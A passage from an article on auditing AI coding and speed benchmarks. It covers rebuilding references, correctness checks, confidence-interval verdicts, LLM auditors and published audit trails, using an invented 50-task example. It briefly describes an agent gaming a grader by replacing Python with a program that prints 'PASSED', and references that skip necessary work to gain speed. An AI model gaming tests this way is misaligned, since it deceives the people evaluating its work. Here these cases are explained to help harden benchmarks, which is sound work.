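4. Time the reference against the baseline in pairs, with new measurements in the declared settings.
5. Sort the task into better, not better or undecided.
6. Fix it, drop it or label it.

For an answer key, a blind comparison with a rival answer takes the place of the timing.

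An invented benchmark of 50 speed tasks, with the same 95% pass mark as GSO, shows how the steps work.

### Running the reference and trying to break it

A clean rebuild reveals references that work only on their author's machine. In the replays by Chen and colleagues, six tasks gave no usable result. Two lacked software that the tests needed, and the other four each had a different problem: a missing data file, an image that would not decode, an instruction that some processors don't support, and output that no longer matched the original code's.

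Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a higher failure rate while preparing test data for *EvolveNet*, a system that improves the software around an AI agent. They ran 400 reference solutions from DS-1000, a collection of data-science coding problems. Of these, 39 failed their own tests, mostly because some libraries were sensitive to the team's set-up.

In the invented benchmark, four references fail to run. The builder restores a missing file for one and corrects the library versions for two. The fourth needs a processor feature that the declared machine lacks, so the builder drops that task, leaving 49.

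A reference always passes the tests used to select it, so those tests can't reveal its mistakes. An audit of *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of 185 coding tasks, therefore ran the references on inputs designed to break the tests. Seven references failed or contradicted their own tests, and 59 tasks had tests too weak to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The audit also used mutation analysis, which plants small errors in correct code and counts how many the tests catch. In a speed benchmark, these checks should come before any timing. *SWE-GPU-Bench* follows this order for models' patches, which must pass every functional test before they are timed.

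Three of the 49 invented references fail new tests. One fails because its test checks for a requirement that isn't in the task, so the builder corrects the test. The other two gain speed by skipping necessary work, so the builder drops them, leaving 47.

The scoring program needs testing too:

| Submission | Correctness tests | Speedup | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Pass | Clearly above 1 | Yes |
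| Baseline or empty patch | Pass | About 1 | No |
| Patch that always returns the same answer | Fail | Ignored | No |
| Script that prints "passed" and does nothing else | Fail | Ignored | No |

In a bug-fixing benchmark, an empty patch should fail the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the 731-task benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending. On the 642 tasks it kept, every reference passes the tests and every empty patch fails them.

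Dan and colleagues also show why testing with an empty patch isn't enough. The original benchmark graded each patch in the container where the agent had been working. A scripted agent could replace the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any source code. They now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the task before grading it.

In the invented benchmark, a deliberately broken patch passes on two tasks because the tests don't run when a library is missing. The builder can install the library for only one of them and drops the other, leaving 46 tasks. The empty patch also succeeds on four tasks, which suggests that their references are weak. One noisy run isn't enough to tell, so the builder waits for the timing results before deciding.

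### The margin and the three verdicts

Before timing anything, the builder sets a margin, the smallest speedup that makes a reference useful as a target. The margin here is 1.10, safely above the speedup of about 1.05 at which unchanged code would pass.

The builder keeps a task for speed scoring only if the lower limit of the 95% interval for its speedup is above 1.10. There are three possible verdicts:

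- **Better:** the whole interval is above 1.10.
- **Not better:** the whole interval is below 1.10. The reference may still be faster than the baseline, but not by enough.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes 1.10.

The builder times every task in eight sessions, each on a newly started machine of the declared type, and treats each session's average as one observation. These are five of the results:

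| Task | Estimated speedup | Variation between sessions | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.82 | 4% | 1.76 to 1.88 | Better |
| B | 1.15 | 3% | 1.12 to 1.18 | Better |
| C | 1.15 | 8% | 1.08 to 1.23 | Undecided |
| D | 1.04 | 2% | 1.02 to 1.06 | Not better |
| E | 1.01 | 15% | 0.89 to 1.14 | Undecided |

An undecided result doesn't show that two versions are equally fast. If it did, anyone could show that a reference made no difference by taking too few measurements. Task E has the lowest estimate, but its true speedup could plausibly be 0.89 or 1.14. Task D has a higher estimate, yet the builder can be confident that its reference falls short. To conclude that two versions are equally fast, the builder would need an interval entirely within a narrow range, such as 0.98 to 1.02.

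More sessions can settle some of these cases. With 16 sessions and the same average and variation, task C's interval would run from 1.102 to 1.200, which is just enough to keep the task.

### How many bad references will get through?

A reference with a true speedup of exactly 1.10 has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and one with a smaller speedup has less. This gives an upper limit:

expected false admissions ≤ 0.025 × number of references that fall short of the margin

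A reference that falls short has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the first timing. If 10 of the 46 invented references fall short, the first timing should therefore admit at most 0.25 of them on average. If a project starts with 10,000 candidates and 9,000 fall short, it could admit up to 225 on average. The real number should be much lower, because a patch with no effect is too far below the margin to pass often. Without a margin, the rule would require only a lower limit above 1, and each patch with no effect would have the full 2.5% chance of passing.

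Each retest gives a bad reference another chance to pass, so a builder who kept retesting until a task passed would eventually admit some tasks with bad references. The builder therefore has to fix the number of retests in advance, and should use only new data for each one. One retest at most doubles the limit, to half a task in this example.

### Fixing, dropping and labelling

In the first timing, 33 of the 46 tasks are "better", 4 are "not better" and 9 are "undecided". The builder retests the nine undecided tasks with 16 new sessions each. Four turn out better, two turn out not better, and three remain undecided.

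The builder then examines the six tasks in the "not better" group. Two have workloads that barely use the changed code, so the builder writes heavier workloads, freezes them, and repeats the checks with new timings. Both references then pass. The references for the other four tasks save too little time on any realistic workload.

| Stage | Result | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and run | 3 fixed, 1 dropped | 49 |
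| New correctness tests | 1 test corrected, 2 dropped | 47 |
| Empty and bad submissions | 1 fixed, 1 dropped | 46 |
| First timing | 33 better, 4 not better, 9 undecided | 33 accepted |
| Retest | 4 better, 2 not better, 3 undecided | 37 accepted |
| New workloads | 2 better | 39 accepted |

The benchmark ends up with 39 tasks scored for speed. Four more remain as correctness tasks with no speed target, and the builder publishes the three undecided tasks, labeled unstable.

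Repairs can introduce new faults, so they need rules. Dan and colleagues' engineers could add missing behaviour to a task's instructions, but not details of the expert's code, and they never changed a test to match an instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, then solved the task from the new instructions. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

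One of these tasks asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires "Sample" for a folder called "Sample.app", but the instructions didn't say to remove the ending. No model had solved the task before the engineers added that rule, but all five systems in the comparison solved it afterward. The team repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks without changing any reference solutions, so the faults they fixed were in the instructions and the grading.

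The check takes little machine time. Suppose each run of the workload takes 5 seconds. A session has 15 timed runs, in five rounds of three, and four warm-up runs, for a total of 95 seconds. Building the two versions takes another five minutes, so a session lasts about 6.6 minutes.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness tests on four submissions per task | 50 × 4 × 6 minutes | 20 |
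| First timing, including four control tasks | 50 × 8 × 6.6 minutes | 44 |
| Retest | 9 × 16 × 6.6 minutes | 16 |
| New workloads | 2 × 8 × 6.6 minutes | 2 |
| Total | | 82 |

Ten machines could finish this in a little over eight hours. At an assumed price of $3 per machine-hour, it would cost about $250.

### Models as reviewers

Language models can do much of the checking. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five models to look for contradictions among the instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment of 50 bioinformatics tasks. The audit cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of the 24 issues (54%), and the five models together found 20 (83%).

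The models and the experts missed different things. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had left it alone, possibly because the program's author had a scientific reason for it. Every model missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio" that the experts had corrected. The models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, which someone had to sort.

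In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged at least one major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. People checked a sample of 56 major findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. The 25.7% is therefore better read as the share of tasks that need review than as an error rate.

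Models find more defects in benchmark tasks when they can also see other models' attempts. Dan and colleagues first had a model compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, which led to flags on 161 tasks. They then ran four agents on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This led to flags on 39 more tasks, because some defects only appear when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

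People still need to make the final decision. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often because the model had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), which covers classical Islamic scholarship, models drafted questions and flagged faults, but human experts decided what to include and revise. Human judgment matters most where specialists legitimately disagree. For speed tasks, people also have to judge whether a workload resembles real use and whether a fast patch leaves out something users need.

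### Checking the checker

An audit is also a measurement, and it can fail without any visible sign. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They changed the format, wording or subject of the questions and checked whether two models' scores moved only when they should. Five kinds of failure occurred, and each could also happen in a speed audit:

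| Failure | What happened in their audit | A possible equivalent in a speed audit |
|---|---|---|
| A change has no effect on the test | Changes to the answer labels never reached the scoring program | The patch doesn't apply, so the audit times the old code twice |
| The program misreads the output | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | A crashed run counts as a very fast one |
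| The scorer breaks the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 looked like fairness but meant a strong preference for stereotypes | The audit uses different inputs from the benchmark |
| The analysis separates the pairs | It resampled the original and changed questions independently | The audit compares paired timings as two separate groups |
| One result has two meanings | A zero could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark | Readers take "undecided" to mean "equal" |

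The team introduced one of these faults while fixing another. Their new scorer searched for two words among a model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer, and the measured effect of changing a question's format or wording became exactly zero. The team noticed only when they looked at the individual outputs. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark counted as confirmed evidence, because two of the team's six required checks were still only proposals. This is one small case study, so it can't show how common such faults are.

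Control tasks with known answers can expose faults like these. The invented benchmark includes four. Two compare identical code, and two add a delay to the baseline so that the reference has a true speedup of 1.3. If the audit labels an identical pair "better" or a delayed pair "not better", the builder should find out why before trusting the audit's other results.

Nie and colleagues used a language model to remove items with faulty reference queries from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Their first, stricter filter rejected 60% of a set of items that people had audited. Models solved the rejected items as often as the accepted ones, so the team concluded that the filter didn't separate good items from bad.

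Faulty references should normally lower the success rate. Suppose models solve 70% of sound items and 10% of faulty ones. If half of the rejected items were faulty, models would solve 40% of them. Equal success rates on accepted and rejected items are therefore good evidence against the strict filter, but not proof, because the rejected group could also contain items that are too easy, which would offset the faulty ones.

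The replacement filter accepted an item unless the reference query failed to run, the hint contradicted the question on a specific fact, or the query left out a stated condition or added an unstated one. Nie and colleagues finalized the rules and the list of items the day before the first reported run finished. However, they had adjusted the rules using earlier success rates, and no independent person audited the result.

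Average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% after Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged. The rise is consistent with those tasks being faulty, but scores would also have risen if the auditor had simply flagged hard tasks.

### What to publish

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the builders did about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

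OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. In the meantime, its scores appeared in product launches and influenced which tools companies bought. OpenAI then published the overall results of its audits of this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro, but not the verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can remove the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores, or check whether OpenAI's reviewers were right.

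Current papers disclose much less than Ganhotra asks for. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored eight papers on agent benchmarks for how much they disclosed, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. None fully identified the container image it had used or gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi was the only scorer, and the scores don't measure whether the papers' results are right.

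For a speed benchmark, a useful audit trail would contain:

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every raw timing, including failed runs | Others can apply a different margin or analysis |
| Hardware, container image, and library and scorer versions | Others can repeat the measurements |
| The interval and verdict for each task | Users can see which tasks are unstable |
| Dropped tasks, with reasons | Others can challenge the decisions |
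| Faults found in the audit itself | Readers can see which numbers changed, and by how much |
| Two scores, one for all tasks and one for the verified ones | Readers can see whether doubtful tasks affect a ranking |
| The date of the next check | Users know when the verdicts may be out of date |

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from long conversations with AI companions, went further in one respect by also releasing the claims that had failed its audit, so that others could check the audit.

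The second score can change a ranking. Suppose someone scores two models on all 46 of the invented tasks that remain after the correctness checks:

| Model | All 46 tasks | 39 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 36 (78%) | 30 (77%) |
| Y | 35 (76%) | 32 (82%) |

Model X leads overall only because it passed six of the seven doubtful tasks, where leaving the code unchanged may be enough to pass. There are too few tasks for either lead to show which model is better, but a reader who saw only the first column wouldn't know that the ranking depends on doubtful references.

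The scorer's version matters because software updates can change old results. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes a newer scorer that misread four files of saved results and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. In another case, one agent trailed another by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks because the scorer never ran on about half of its conversations, which were counted as failures. Grading them closed the gap. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the scorer graded, along with any differences after regrading.

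A yearly check would be reasonable for most benchmarks, or sooner if the machine type, libraries or scorer change. Better models are another reason to recheck, since they run into faults that weaker models never reached.

### The objections: cost and lost tasks

The timing costs little. If builds took as long as in the invented example, eight sessions for each of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks would take about 440 machine-hours, or $1,300 at the example's price. Human review is more expensive. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. A small academic team may not be able to afford that for a large benchmark, but it can still run the automatic checks, review a random sample and label the rest as unreviewed.

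Losing hard tasks is a more serious concern. On the cleaned SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks, so the benchmark can barely separate the best models. But much of the lost difficulty came from flaws in the tasks. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any model configuration before the repair. Some real difficulty remains, since scores on a selected set of 51 hard tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

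Discarding tasks can still change what a benchmark measures. Dan and colleagues dropped 33 tasks because the tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details, and they chose not to write new ones. Nie and colleagues removed every problem that used TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, from their version of DS-1000 because too few of the references worked. A speed margin also removes small but real improvements, and noisy workloads, such as programs with many threads, are more likely to be left undecided.

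Builders can limit this by running extra sessions on undecided tasks and by labelling doubtful ones instead of deleting them. They should also compare the dropped tasks with the accepted ones by project, patch size and type of optimisation. They should look more closely at tasks that models fail, but should not remove a task for that reason alone.
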